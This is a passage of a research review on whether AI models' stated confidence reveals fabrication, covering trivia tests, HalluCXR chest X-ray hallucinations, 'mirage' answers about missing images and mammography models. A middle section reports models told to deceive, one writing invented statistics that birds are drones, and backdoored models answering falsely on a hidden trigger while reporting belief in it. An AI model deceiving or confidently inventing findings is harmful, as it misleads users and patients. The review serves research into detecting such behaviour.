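The proof is sound, but its definition of honesty is very strict. A model that truthfully replies that it doesn't know of any such study counts as dishonest in world A, where the study exists. Most people would call that reply honest and say that the model lacks knowledge.

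The theorem also assumes that the model stays the same when the world changes, but real models learn from text written in the world they are used in. If Yamamoto had published the study, other papers might have cited it, and a model trained on those papers would differ from one trained in world B. So the result applies mainly to facts that leave no usable trace in the training data.

The theorem also does not involve confidence. Suppose a model answers 100 questions about everyday facts, gets 98 right and states 98% confidence each time. It then guesses at the findings of 100 obscure studies, some real and some invented, gets 30 right and states 30% confidence each time. It cannot distinguish the real studies from the invented ones, as the theorem requires, but its confidence is perfectly calibrated and its AUROC over all 200 questions is 0.87. The theorem rules out certainty about each case,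 but a confidence score is useful if it is lower on the kinds of question the model more often gets wrong.

Text-only models seem to have some information about whether they are inventing a fact. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives an example in which DeepSeek-V3 was asked three times for a person's birthday and told to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. Each reply on its own looks like knowledge, but a model that had learned the date would probably have repeated it.

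Mason's second theorem is about training. Here the model can consult documents or other observations, so it could in principle behave differently in the two worlds. A supervisor rewards its answers but can put only limited effort into checking them. If checking a plausible fabrication takes more effort than that, the supervisor sees the same thing in world A and world B and gives the same reward. The training update is then the same too, so this feedback cannot teach the model to give the answer in one world and decline in the other. Adding judges who see only what the supervisor passes on doesn't help.

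This is a real difficulty for claims that nobody can practically check. But the computer-checked part of the argument proves only that the updates are identical for that response. Mason then argues informally that honest behavior can't be learned. Training also includes many claims that supervisors can check, and a model might apply what it learns from those, such as declining when it has little to go on, to claims they can't check. Whether it does is an empirical question that the theorem doesn't settle. Mason also says the theorem doesn't cover training with careful offline checking.

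### Trivia and biographies with newer models

Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, found much better separation with newer models and ordinary questions. They asked DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 the same 100 TriviaQA questions, and compared the confidence stated alongside each answer with the probability of being right that the model gave in a second call, and with the answer's agreement with three more sampled answers. The table shows the AUROC of each signal.

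| Model | Stated with the answer | Stated in a second call | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 0.956 | 0.920 | 0.765 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.937 | 0.959 | 0.790 |

Agreement did worse partly because the models repeated their mistakes. All three extra samples agreed with four of DeepSeek Flash's nine wrong answers and two of Claude Sonnet 5's eight.

With so few errors, the figures are imprecise. Moving one of DeepSeek Flash's wrong answers from the bottom of the confidence ranking to the top would lower its AUROC by 0.11. The results also depend on corrections to the benchmark. Meyer and colleagues checked by hand every answer that the scoring program had marked wrong, and found several that were right. For example, the benchmark listed ten Grand Slam titles for Jimmy Connors, but the model's answer of eight was correct. After they corrected the scores and dropped one disputed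 question, accuracy rose from 86% to 90.9% for DeepSeek Flash and from 88% to 91.9% for Claude Sonnet 5. Marking right answers wrong makes stated confidence seem a worse guide to correctness than it is. Meyer and colleagues report no similar check of the answers marked right, which could have revealed some that were wrong.

They also tested how much the wording of the confidence question matters. They kept each answer fixed and asked again in two ways that should give the same result: how likely the answer was to be right, from 0 to 100, and how likely it was to be wrong. The stated confidence moved by 4 to 8 points on average, depending on the model and wording. The new wording alone moved between four and nine of the 99 answers across an 80% threshold. Each model made only eight or nine errors, so rewording the question could change a gate's decision on about as many answers as there were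 errors to catch.

TriviaQA doesn't ask about invented syndromes, so none of this contradicts Mason's claim about plausible inventions. A second test was slightly more relevant to that claim. DeepSeek Flash wrote five claims about each of 20 people and stated its confidence in each claim. Claude Sonnet 5 then compared the claims with the person's Wikipedia article without seeing the confidence. A manual check overturned 15 of Sonnet's 20 "contradicted" labels. In the final count, 83 claims were supported, five were contradicted, and 12 were neither supported nor contradicted by the article. Mean confidence was 91.9% on supported claims and 83.0% on contradicted ones, and confidence separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.884. One of the five contradicted claims had a confidence of at least 90%.

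That is the right direction, but five false claims are far too few for a reliable estimate. The AUROC also leaves out the 12 unsettled claims, where fabrications may be more common, since an invented detail about someone's life is often one that no article mentions.

### Falsehood on instruction

A model can also write something false because someone told it to. *Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026) studied this in three open models: Qwen3-32B, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4.7-Flash. After each answer, the model rated how likely the answer was to be factually correct (belief) and how firmly it could defend the answer if challenged, whether or not it was true (commitment). Both ratings used ten-step scales, which the team converted to numbers between 0 and 1.

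When models were told to give a false answer, their belief fell sharply and their commitment fell less. On a set of ethical dilemmas, Qwen3-32B's belief dropped by 0.81 and its commitment by 0.54 when it was told to state a falsehood plainly. Commitment stayed high only when the prompt required it. When Qwen3-32B was told to make its deceptive answers appear honest, mean commitment was 0.44 and belief 0.07. When the prompt also required maximum certainty, commitment rose to 0.85, about its level on honest answers, while belief was 0.05. GPT-OSS-20B, told to answer falsely, wrote an enthusiastic article with invented statistics claiming that birds are government drones. It rated its commitment at 0.65 and its belief at 0.05.

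The models could have reported low belief in their answers only because they had been told to be wrong. To test this, Asad and colleagues showed each model its answer again in a fresh chat without the instruction. On the dilemmas, belief stayed near 0.05 for Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-20B. On the other two sets of questions it usually rose, but only to between 0.07 and 0.27. The instruction therefore accounts for some of the low belief, but not most of it.

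Low belief was also a sign of deception when nobody had explicitly asked the model to deceive, as when a scenario cast it as a seller of counterfeit fashion. On the two sets of such scenarios, AUROC for detecting deceptive answers was 0.884 and 0.864 for Qwen3-32B, and 0.716 and 0.825 for GLM-4.7-Flash.

These results do not carry over to fabrication by mistake. A model that lies about whether birds are real has learned that they are, and a separate question about truth can reveal this. A model that invents a syndrome by mistake may have learned nothing that contradicts it. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) found that the parts of a model that produce its stated confidence respond to the answer it has chosen, largely regardless of whether that answer is correct.

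One of Asad and colleagues' own tests supports the same conclusion. They took models that other researchers had trained to answer yes-or-no questions falsely whenever an irrelevant trigger, such as a female name, appeared in the prompt. Nothing in the prompt told these models to lie. Two of the models had mean belief of 0.84 and 0.87 in their false answers. For one of these, Qwen2.5-72B, neither belief nor commitment separated false answers from true ones better than chance. Stated belief can expose a falsehood when the model still treats it as false, but most fabrications that worry users are probably more like the triggered answers, which the model reports as true.

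### What an image changes

An image gives a model evidence about the world beyond what is in the question, so Mason's first theorem no longer applies. Two patients' X-rays may come with the same question, whether a lung has collapsed, but because the images differ, one model can answer correctly for both patients. An image also makes many fabrications easier to check, since a person can compare the reported finding with the picture instead of searching the literature for a study that may not exist. For an X-ray, that person has to be a radiologist, so the check still takes an expert's time.

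However, the model has to use the image. If it answers from the wording of the question and what such images usually show, then, like a text-only model, it has no basis for telling the two patients apart. Its stated confidence would then reflect how common a collapsed lung is, or how natural the answer sounds, instead of what is visible. The image may also not contain the answer. A chest X-ray doesn't show which drugs the patient takes, so a model that names one has fabricated it, just as it would have without the image.

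## Invented findings on chest X-rays

In HalluCXR, the benchmark that Wang and Li published in May 2026, every question comes with a chest X-ray that a radiologist has already described. Wang and Li took 856 frontal X-rays of 220 patients from MIMIC-CXR, a public collection from a single hospital. Of these, 153 showed none of the 12 abnormal findings they checked for, 212 showed one, 241 showed two or three, and 250 showed four or more. They gave every image to six models with three prompts:

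- Describe all visible findings, with their location and severity.
- Say whether there is evidence of one named finding, starting with yes or no.
- Give a differential diagnosis, meaning a list of conditions that could explain the image.

The six models produced 15,408 outputs, and every prompt also asked for a confidence from 0 to 100%. Two of the models, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5.1, run in the cloud, and three are small open VLMs: Qwen2-VL, InternVL2 and LLaVA-NeXT. The sixth, BiomedCLIP, measures how closely an image matches the name of each finding and lists the findings that score at least 0.5, instead of generating text.

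### Counting the errors

A program called the CheXpert labeler extracted the reference labels from the radiologists' reports. A second program searched each output for the 12 findings, accounting for negations such as "no evidence of". It flagged outputs that named a finding the labels did not support (a fabrication) or left out one they confirmed (an omission). Findings that the radiologist had called uncertain did not count either way. Two co-authors with clinical informatics training checked 250 outputs by hand, and the program's results closely matched theirs. Its F1 score, which accounts for both false alarms and missed errors, was 0.959 out of 1.

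For the other six types of error, and for severity, Wang and Li relied on an AI judge, mainly Gemini. This part is much weaker. The judge found errors in 34 of the 38 outputs that human annotators considered clean. Its severity ratings were within one point of the human ratings 97.1% of the time, but the scale has only three points. Its severe-error rates, from 36.4% of outputs for BiomedCLIP to 80.2% for Qwen2-VL, are therefore probably too high.

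The labels have problems too. *VisualCheXbert* (2021) explains that the CheXpert labeler marks a finding "blank", not "negative", when the report doesn't mention it. HalluCXR seems to treat both as absent, so if a model reports a finding that the radiologist saw but didn't write down, it would be counted as a fabrication. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes frequent disagreement between such automatic labels and radiologists' own.

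### What the models invent and what they miss

The table shows the share of each model's outputs that the program flagged for at least one fabrication or omission, and the ECE of the model's confidence.

| Model | All outputs | Normal X-rays | Description | Yes/no | Diagnosis | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 82.3% | 43.4% | 83.2% | 65.0% | 98.8% | 0.725 |
| InternVL2 | 76.6% | 70.8% | 97.2% | 33.9% | 98.6% | – |
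| Gemini 3 Flash | 71.2% | 89.1% | 95.7% | 20.8% | 97.2% | 0.113 |
| GPT-5.1 | 71.1% | 54.0% | 86.9% | 29.8% | 96.5% | 0.411 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 67.1% | 69.3% | 81.7% | 20.9% | 98.8% | 0.282 |
| BiomedCLIP | 61.9% | 7.6% | 79.1% | 27.6% | 79.1% | 0.181 |

The diagnosis column is weak evidence against the models. A differential diagnosis is supposed to include conditions the patient may not have, and the program probably counts many of these as fabrications.

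The yes/no column makes some models look better than they are. The named finding was present in 79% of these questions, so a model that always says yes is wrong 21% of the time, almost exactly the error rate of Gemini 3 Flash and LLaVA-NeXT. Their balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on present and absent findings, was 52.7% and 50.0%, and chance is 50%. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) found an extreme case of the same effect in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*. A text-only model that never received the X-rays got 91.8% right on a set of questions where every finding was present.

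A normal X-ray has no findings to omit, so every flagged output contains a fabrication. All five text-writing models invented findings on normal X-rays in at least 43% of their outputs. The tendency to answer yes adds to these fabrications, because the right answer to a yes/no question about a normal X-ray is always no. The judge rated 51.9% of the errors on normal X-rays as severe, against 27.4% to 43.8% for the other groups, and Wang and Li say that normal X-rays lead to the most severe errors. But when we count outputs with at least one severe error, only Gemini 3 Flash did worst on normal X-rays.

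The models most often invented common findings: lung opacity (a whitish area in the lung), fluid around the lung, and an enlarged heart. They most often missed rarer ones, with omission rates of 79.8% for a widened central chest, 75.0% for fractures and 71.2% for a collapsed lung, though only 18 images had a confirmed fracture and 21 a collapsed lung. The models made 44,888 errors across all eight error types. About half were fabrications and 30% were omissions.

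This balance may not hold at other hospitals. In *Auditing Medical Vision-Language Models on Chest Radiographs* (2026), the medical model CheXagent's false-positive rate for a partly collapsed lung was 56 percentage points higher on the MIMIC-CXR collection than on another. On a third collection, Google's medical vision-language model MedGemma made 21,862 judgments and never reported a finding as present.

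### Testing the conclusion about confidence

Qwen2-VL stated 100% confidence in 89% of its responses, and 73.6% of those contained errors. Wang and Li conclude from this and the ECE figures that self-reported confidence cannot serve as a reliable safety indicator. ECE alone can't establish that, and they report no AUROC for confidence.

For Qwen2-VL, however, the published figures put a ceiling on AUROC. Out of 1,000 responses, 890 would state 100%, and about 655 of these would be wrong and 235 right. The best case for the signal is that the other 110 are all wrong. Every right response then beats those 110 and ties with the 655:

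$$\text{AUROC} \le \frac{110 + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 655}{765} \approx 0.57$$

So the conclusion is correct for this model, at least for the responses behind these figures. Those responses can't be all of Qwen2-VL's outputs, because its overall error rate was 82.3%. If 89% of its outputs had an error rate of 73.6%, the overall rate could be at most 76.5%, even if the other 11% were all wrong. At least about a quarter of its outputs must therefore be missing from the confidence analysis, and the missing outputs must have a higher error rate than the rest.

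The missing outputs probably had no readable confidence value, which is why Wang and Li dropped InternVL2 from the analysis. They also limited outputs to 512 tokens, so a long report may have been cut off before the model stated its confidence. This explanation is an inference, and it fits some models better than others. GPT-5.1's differential diagnoses averaged 2,752 characters, about as much English as 512 tokens can hold, but Qwen2-VL's averaged 1,499, well below that limit.

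Gemini 3 Flash's low ECE of 0.113 seems to result from the same selection. Only 28.8% of its outputs were free of errors, so if the ECE covered every output, its mean confidence could be no higher than about 40%, which would be very unusual for a VLM. If the ECE came mostly from yes/no replies, 79.2% of which were right, a mean confidence of 90% would fit. Gemini 3 Flash was right that often only because the correct answer was usually yes. With equal numbers of present and absent findings, its accuracy would have been about 53%, and a mean confidence of 90% would have given an ECE of about 0.37.

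The 73.6% also doesn't measure confident fabrication, because Qwen2-VL tended to answer no, and about 96% of its errors on yes/no questions were denials of findings that were present. BiomedCLIP's ECE doesn't belong in the comparison, because BiomedCLIP writes no text and so can't state a confidence. Its "confidence" is presumably the similarity score.

For the other models, the closest thing to a test of whether confidence separates errors from correct responses is a statistical model that predicts errors from response length, confidence, prompt type and the number of findings in the image. Its AUROC was 0.858, compared with 0.843 for length alone, so confidence, prompt type and number of findings together added very little.

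### One number for a whole report

HalluCXR counts a description as wrong if it contains any error or omission. By that standard, Gemini 3 Flash needed to state about 4% confidence in its descriptions to be calibrated, but the prompt did not tell it that its confidence would be judged this way.

In *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2026) show that measured calibration can depend heavily on how a report's correctness is defined. They had MedGemma write reports on X-rays from MIMIC-CXR and give each report a confidence from 0 to 10. Three raters then scored every sentence in 50 of the reports. MedGemma's ECE was 0.537 when measured against the average score, but 0.842 when measured against whether a majority of raters accepted every sentence, for the same reports and stated confidence. AUROC was near chance under both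 definitions (0.519 and 0.489), so the confidence would have been little help in deciding which reports to accept under either one.

When a model rates its confidence in a whole answer, it is unclear which facts the rating reflects. In *Fact-Level Confidence Calibration and Self-Correction*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2024) compared confidence in whole answers with confidence in each fact, using text-only models that are now old. Whole-answer confidence was distributed much like confidence in the most certain fact. If VLMs do the same, a report of an obviously enlarged heart and a doubtful nodule will get the confidence score of the heart finding. A gate that stops doubtful reports needs a score that reflects the least certain finding. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* describes a system that splits an answer into short claims, scores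 each, and takes the mean or minimum of the scores. If it took the minimum, the nodule's low score would stop the report.

Confidence scores for individual claims help only if they track correctness. When Bani-Harouni and colleagues had MedGemma state its confidence after every sentence, the scores had an AUROC of 0.558, where 0.5 is chance. Keeping only the sentences with the top score would have discarded 78% of all sentences and raised the share supported by the radiologist's report from 42.5% to only 44.7%.

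This method still doesn't score omissions. Asking a separate yes/no question about each finding would give each "no" its own confidence score, but the model may be confident in a wrong "no". Kale and Bajwa (2026), in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, asked five open models about 864 X-rays, half of which showed a collapsed lung. Qwen2.5-VL 7B, a successor to Qwen2-VL, answered no every time. Its explanations often described the sign of a collapsed lung and then denied that it was there. Its mean confidence was 97.6%, measured by token probability rather than stated by the model. Lingshu, a medical model built on Qwen2.5-VL, identified 67% of the X-rays that showed a collapsed lung, so the images did contain usable evidence.

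### Separation on other medical images

HalluCXR does not report the AUROC of stated confidence, but several other studies do. In *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026) asked open VLMs questions about radiology images. On yes/no and similar closed questions, the AUROC was 0.522 for InternVL3 8B and 0.600 for Qwen3-VL 8B. On open questions, it was 0.614 and 0.710. They then used answers of known correctness to fit a simple correction to the confidence scale. Average ECE for the models of this size fell from 0.243 to 0.038 on closed questions and from 0.419 to 0.042 on open ones. AUROC did not change, so a hospital could use such a correction to lower an ECE like GPT-5.1's and still be no better at finding the errors.

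Stated confidence can also stop separating right answers from wrong ones as questions get harder. In *Just how sure are you?*, Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026) tested MedGemma on three sets of medical image questions. As its accuracy fell from 70.5% to 45.5% to 23.8% across the sets, the AUROC of its stated confidence fell from 0.628 to 0.533 to 0.486.

Older commercial models did no better on children's wrist X-rays. In *Zero-shot multimodal large language models underperform a domain-trained CNN baseline*, Gemini 1.5 Pro stated 90% confidence for 99.4% of images. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's mean confidence was 79.0% when it was right about a fracture and 79.2% when it was wrong, and GPT-4o was more confident when it was wrong.

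*Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) reports a somewhat better result, with models agreeing with dermatologists more often when their confidence was higher. For Gemini 3 Flash Preview, agreement reached 67% at the top confidence rating of five out of five. But these figures pool each model's first-choice diagnosis with its lower-ranked ones. Confidence in the first choices barely varied, averaging 4.1 to 4.2 with a standard deviation of 0.3 to 0.5, so much of the trend may only reflect that models rate their first choice above their second.

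### Response length as a warning sign

Wang and Li propose response length as a better signal. Outputs with errors averaged 1,297 characters, while those without errors averaged 402. Length predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.782 across all models, 0.908 for InternVL2, 0.898 for Gemini 3 Flash and 0.881 for LLaVA-NeXT.

Most of this reflects the type of prompt. Yes/no questions get short replies with few errors, while descriptions and diagnoses are long and nearly always contain an error. Based on the error rates in the table above, a gate that ignored length and ranked outputs only by prompt type, with yes/no replies as safest and diagnoses as riskiest, would have an AUROC of 0.901 for InternVL2, 0.914 for Gemini 3 Flash and 0.892 for LLaVA-NeXT. Ranking by length does better for only one of the three models, by 0.007.

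Wang and Li checked for the problem by computing AUROC within each type of prompt. It was 0.449 for yes/no questions, 0.645 for descriptions and 0.789 for diagnoses. Even the figure for diagnoses is doubtful. If it pools all six models, as it appears to, about two thirds of the error-free diagnoses come from BiomedCLIP, whose lists average 128 characters. Knowing only whether an output came from BiomedCLIP would give an AUROC of about 0.77. The suggested threshold of 745 characters would mostly accept yes/no replies and send nearly every written report to a radiologist, and a hospital could do that without measuring length.

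Length and fabrication are still linked. In *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025) found that invented objects in descriptions of everyday photographs tend to come late in the text. When the researchers cropped the photographs to about a third of their area, or put two sentences of description in the prompt, the inventions came earlier. They suggest that once a model has described what it recognised, it fills out the text with things that usually appear alongside it, so length itself is not the cause. Models may invent so much on normal X-rays partly because there is little to report.

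### Voting among models

HalluCXR's other remedy is to combine the six models. Counting a finding whenever any model mentions it gives a fabrication rate of 0.329 per finding and an omission rate of 0.124. Requiring three models to agree cuts fabrication to 0.054 but raises omission to 0.530, which is more than half of the real findings. Weighting each model by its past record on each finding gives a fabrication rate of 0.050 and an omission rate of 0.519. Wang and Li highlight this as an 84.8% reduction in fabrication, but the reduction is from the 0.329 rate for all six models combined, not from the rate for a single model.

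Weighting votes by the inverse of each model's ECE gave the best overall balance, with a fabrication rate of 0.099 and an omission rate of 0.358. Gemini 3 Flash got 39.5% of the weight because of its low ECE, although it invented findings on normal X-rays more often than any other model.

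## Questions about missing, blank or unrelated images

Counting fabrications on a real X-ray requires someone to decide what the X-ray shows, and HalluCXR's automatic labels are open to dispute. Removing the X-ray gives the cleanest test of stated confidence, because any finding the model then reports is a fabrication. If confidence depends on what is in the image, it should fall sharply when there is no image.

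A model can answer some visual questions from their wording, so how far its confidence should fall when the image is missing depends on whether that confidence refers to the answer or to a claim about what the image shows. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, gave GPT-5.1 1,042 multiple-choice questions about microscope images without the images. It got 44% right, compared with 61.5% with the images and about 20% for random guessing. A stated confidence of 44% in those answers would be calibrated, but for a claim about what the missing image shows, calibrated confidence would be zero.

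### The mirage effect

Asadi and colleagues use "mirage" for a model's description of an image it never received, written without any sign of doubt. To measure how often models do this, they used Phantom-0, a set of 200 open-ended questions in 20 categories, including medical scans, licence plates, paintings and circuit diagrams. Each question refers to an image, as in "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?", but the model receives only the text. GPT-5 then checked whether each reply mentioned a missing image or expressed uncertainty. The mirage rate is the share of replies that did neither.

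Every leading model tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, had an average rate above 60%. The University of Virginia's *mirage lesson plan* lists averages of 90.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 86% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 81% for GPT-5.1. The models invented specific details. Gemini 3 Pro reported a Texas licence plate, BYR 3342, and counted exactly 98 people in a crowd. Asked which tissue a slide showed, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

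The rates rose to between 90% and 100% for most models when the researchers added a common evaluation instruction to base statements on the visual evidence in the data. Adding "Number of attachments: 1" also raised them, even in the companies' own chat apps, where models otherwise detected the missing image more often than they did through the programming interfaces. Both additions falsely imply that an image is present, so these higher rates partly measure how readily a model accepts a false premise. But the situation is realistic, because software can add an attachment count automatically and then fail to upload the file.

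Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of medical image without providing any image, 200 times for each kind. The prompt again included a line claiming one attachment. The model named a disease more often than it answered "normal" or gave no diagnosis, although those two were among the most common single outcomes. The diseases included melanoma, carcinoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. The request may explain part of this, since someone who asks for a diagnosis usually suspects something is wrong.

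The paper calls such answers confident because their prose expresses no doubt, but the researchers never asked the models to state a confidence. We can't tell from the experiment whether the licence plate would have come with a stated confidence of 95% or 5%. Tone and stated confidence can differ, as they did in GPT-OSS-20B's enthusiastic article about bird drones.

In another experiment, GPT-5.1 answered multiple-choice questions without their images. One prompt didn't mention that the image was missing, while the other said so and told the model to take its best guess. Accuracy was mostly lower with the instruction to guess. On MMMU-Pro, it was lower in 23 of 30 subjects and higher in five. Asadi and colleagues infer that when the model answers as if it had the image, it uses patterns in the questions that it doesn't use when told to guess. This is plausible, but the instruction also asked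 for a written reason, which could have affected accuracy by itself. Under either explanation, a correct answer is weak evidence that a model used the image.

### How much depends on the request

Marcus, in *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models*, called the paper damning. Later tests found more mixed results, because the rate depends heavily on how the question is asked.

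Siddharth Vohra, a master's student at Carnegie Mellon University, found a much lower rate of fabrication than Asadi and colleagues did. Sapio (2026), in *CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data*, reports that he collected about 11,700 replies from Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini to questions about absent chest X-rays, brain scans and skin photographs. The models pointed out the missing image 82% of the time and invented a diagnosis 18% of the time. The questions came from 12 simulated patients, and the invented diagnoses varied with the patient's description. Claude diagnosed melanoma in nearly every reply to a 65-year-old white man with a mole, and GPT-5 named sarcoidosis, a rare inflammatory disease, for about 77% of young Black patients with a chest X-ray question. Such answers would show high agreement across repeated samples, so using agreement to measure confidence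 would make these fabrications look reliable.

*AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) cites tests by OpenAI in which o3 answered questions about deleted images 86.7% of the time. o3 was the best-calibrated model in Xuan and colleagues' study, where every question came with its image. Good calibration when images are present evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will detect a missing one.

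Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, tested 14 VLMs, including some from 2026. They paired each question in turn with its own image, a different image from the same field, an image from another field, and a black rectangle. In one prompt, they asked the model for a direct answer without explanation, or only the letter for multiple-choice questions. In the other, they asked it first to classify the image as related to the question, unrelated or blank, and to decline unless it was related. They divided the number of mirages by all inputs, a quarter of which were valid, so their rates can't exceed 75%. The table shows these rates as shares of the invalid inputs instead.

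| Model | Direct answer | Classify the image first |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.4% | 15.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 91.9% | 16.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.8% | 23.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 98.1% | 13.2% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 99.6% | 79.5% |

The first column overstates the problem because a model told to answer with only a letter can't object, and its answer counts as one that expresses no doubt. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) found that such an instruction raised the mirage rate of Qwen2.5-VL 7B from 44.7% to 89.9%. It also checked the judging prompt from *Mirage*, which Miah and colleagues had reused, against human labels. People agreed on fewer than half of the replies the prompt marked as mirages, partly because it counts replies that correctly describe the wrong image, which can't happen in Phantom-0.

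The second column is more informative because it shows that the stronger models can often tell when an image is missing or wrong, though they may not use this when they answer. The model's input differs when the image is missing, unlike in Mason's two worlds, so the model could in principle always notice. Asking the model directly whether the image fits may therefore be more useful for a gate than asking how confident it is, though Llama 3.2's result shows that this doesn't work for every model. *Mirage Probes* looks inside the model for information about whether the image is missing or wrong, and *Beyond the Evidence Boundary* (2026) extends the test to medical images that get gradually worse.

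### Why training leaves the gap

Ahmed and colleagues trace mirages to the way VLMs learn. In training, a model sees an image $V$ and a question $Q$ and tries to give a high probability to the answer $A$. Its loss is the average penalty for giving the right answer a low probability. They compare the best model that uses the image with the best one that ignores it. The difference in loss is

$$H(A \mid Q) - H(A \mid Q, V) = I(A; V \mid Q),$$

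where $H$ is the uncertainty that remains about the answer and $I$ is the information that the image adds once the question is known. Take a yes/no question that the image always settles. If half the answers are yes, ignoring the image costs one bit per question. If 90% are yes, it costs only 0.47 bits, so the pressure to look is less than half as strong.

The second part of their argument concerns inputs that never occur in training. If every training question comes with the right image, the loss doesn't depend on how the model responds to a blank one, so training doesn't teach it to decline. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the model then answers as if it had the most likely image for that question. Commercial developers may well include missing images in their training, which would help explain the refusals in Vohra's study.

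To test this, Ahmed and colleagues retrained Qwen2.5-VL 7B. Training only on questions with valid images raised its mirage rate from 44.7% to 96.4%. That fits the argument, but the short training answers may also have taught the model to reply without comment, as the direct-answer instruction did. Adding blank images to the training data, with a refusal as the correct response, removed mirages on blank images, but the rate on wrong images was still 91.6%, so the model learned to decline only the kind of invalid input it was trained on.

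Their full method first trains the model to match questions with the right images, then uses blank images and two kinds of wrong image. On a separate test set, averaged over four training runs, mirages fell from 73.9% to 0.4% on blank images and from 23.7% to 3.5% on images from another field. On wrong images from the same field, they fell only from 37.5% to 24.4%. But the model also declined 14.8% of valid images, up from 2.6%. In one run with InternVL3 8B, the overall mirage rate was 2.9%, but the model declined 44.3% of valid images. A low mirage rate can therefore be a result of the model declining too often.

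### Stated confidence without a mammogram

In *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models*, Nam, Fensore and colleagues (2026) asked models to state their confidence as a number, which none of the experiments above did. They tested four small open models: MedGemma 4B and Lingshu 7B, which have medical training, and the general-purpose Qwen2-VL 7B and InternVL3 8B. The models answered multiple-choice questions about breast X-rays from two collections, RSNA and EMBED. Each RSNA question comes with one image, and each EMBED question comes with a whole exam of up to 15 images.

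One task was to give the BI-RADS category, which runs from 0 to 6 and summarises what a mammogram means for the patient. Category 1 means the result is normal, and category 6 means a biopsy has already confirmed cancer. The other task, on RSNA only, was to rate breast density from A to D. Each model chose an answer, scored every option from 0 to 100 for how likely it was to be correct, and explained its choice in a sentence. The scores didn't have to add up to 100.

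Nam and colleagues added "None of the above" to the options and repeated each question with an unrelated photograph, with a blank grey image and with no image. "None of the above" is the correct answer in all three conditions. Without that option, a model would have had to pick a category, so its choice would not show whether it had noticed the problem.

On real exams from EMBED, MedGemma was right 36.7% of the time, and its mean confidence in its chosen answer was 57. When the images were blank or absent, its mean confidence was 95. It chose "None of the above" in at most 3.7% of those cases, so it nearly always picked a category without any image evidence.

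These averages are enough to show that a confidence gate would fail. For example, a gate that accepts answers with confidence above 80 would accept a larger share of the replies to blank exams than of the replies to real ones. Confidence cannot exceed 100, so a mean of 95 for blank exams requires at least three quarters of those replies to be above 80. With a mean of 57 for real exams, at most 71% of the replies can be above 80.

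A rise this large was not typical of the study. On RSNA, confidence in the chosen answer was mostly between 90 and 100 with or without a valid image. More generally, confidence didn't fall when the evidence was missing. *LookBack* (2026) similarly reports that a confidence score computed from a model's output probabilities stayed largely unchanged when the researchers removed the image or swapped in another.

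Confidence may rise on blank exams because they contain nothing that conflicts with the model's default answer, whereas a real exam may contain details that count against each category. This guess fits an experiment in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026), which hid parts of two VLMs' own written reasoning before the models stated their confidence. Confidence fell slightly as the researchers hid up to three quarters of the reasoning, then rose again when they hid all of it. Stated confidence may be high by default and fall only when the model has partial or conflicting evidence.

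### What "None of the above" tells us

InternVL3's confidence on EMBED also rose, from 18.5 on real exams to 57.6 on invalid ones. Nam and colleagues present this alongside MedGemma's rise, but the two differ because InternVL3 chose "None of the above" for 75.8% of invalid exams, compared with 0.1% of real ones. High confidence in that answer is appropriate when there is no mammogram, so a rise is a fault only when the model still picks a category.

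InternVL3's stated confidence on invalid exams averaged 57.6, and it picked a category for 24.2% of them. Even if it stated 100 every time it picked one, those replies would contribute only 24.2 points to the average. Correct refusals must therefore account for at least 33.4 points, more than half of the average, assuming that both published figures cover the same three conditions.

A refusal is informative only if the model refuses less often on real images. The table shows how often each model chose "None of the above" on RSNA. If $p_1$ is the rate on invalid images and $p_0$ the rate on real ones, the AUROC of this choice as a detector of invalid images is $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 + p_1 - p_0)$.

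| Model | BI-RADS: real | Invalid | AUROC | Density: real | Invalid | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 4B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.50 | 0.0% | 12.7% | 0.56 |
| Lingshu 7B | 0.0% | 20.6% | 0.60 | 0.0% | 20.9% | 0.60 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 62.8% | 91.7% | 0.64 | 33.2% | 81.5% | 0.74 |
| InternVL3 8B | 13.7% | 91.0% | 0.89 | 0.0% | 75.3% | 0.88 |

On the BI-RADS task, Qwen2-VL and InternVL3 did equally well on the invalid images. But Qwen2-VL also refused most of the real mammograms, so much of its success comes from a general tendency to refuse. When Nam and colleagues shuffled the options for real images and added new ones such as "Not Assessable", 99% of Qwen2-VL's BI-RADS answers changed, mostly to one of the non-committal options. MedGemma, by contrast, gave every invalid image a BI-RADS category.

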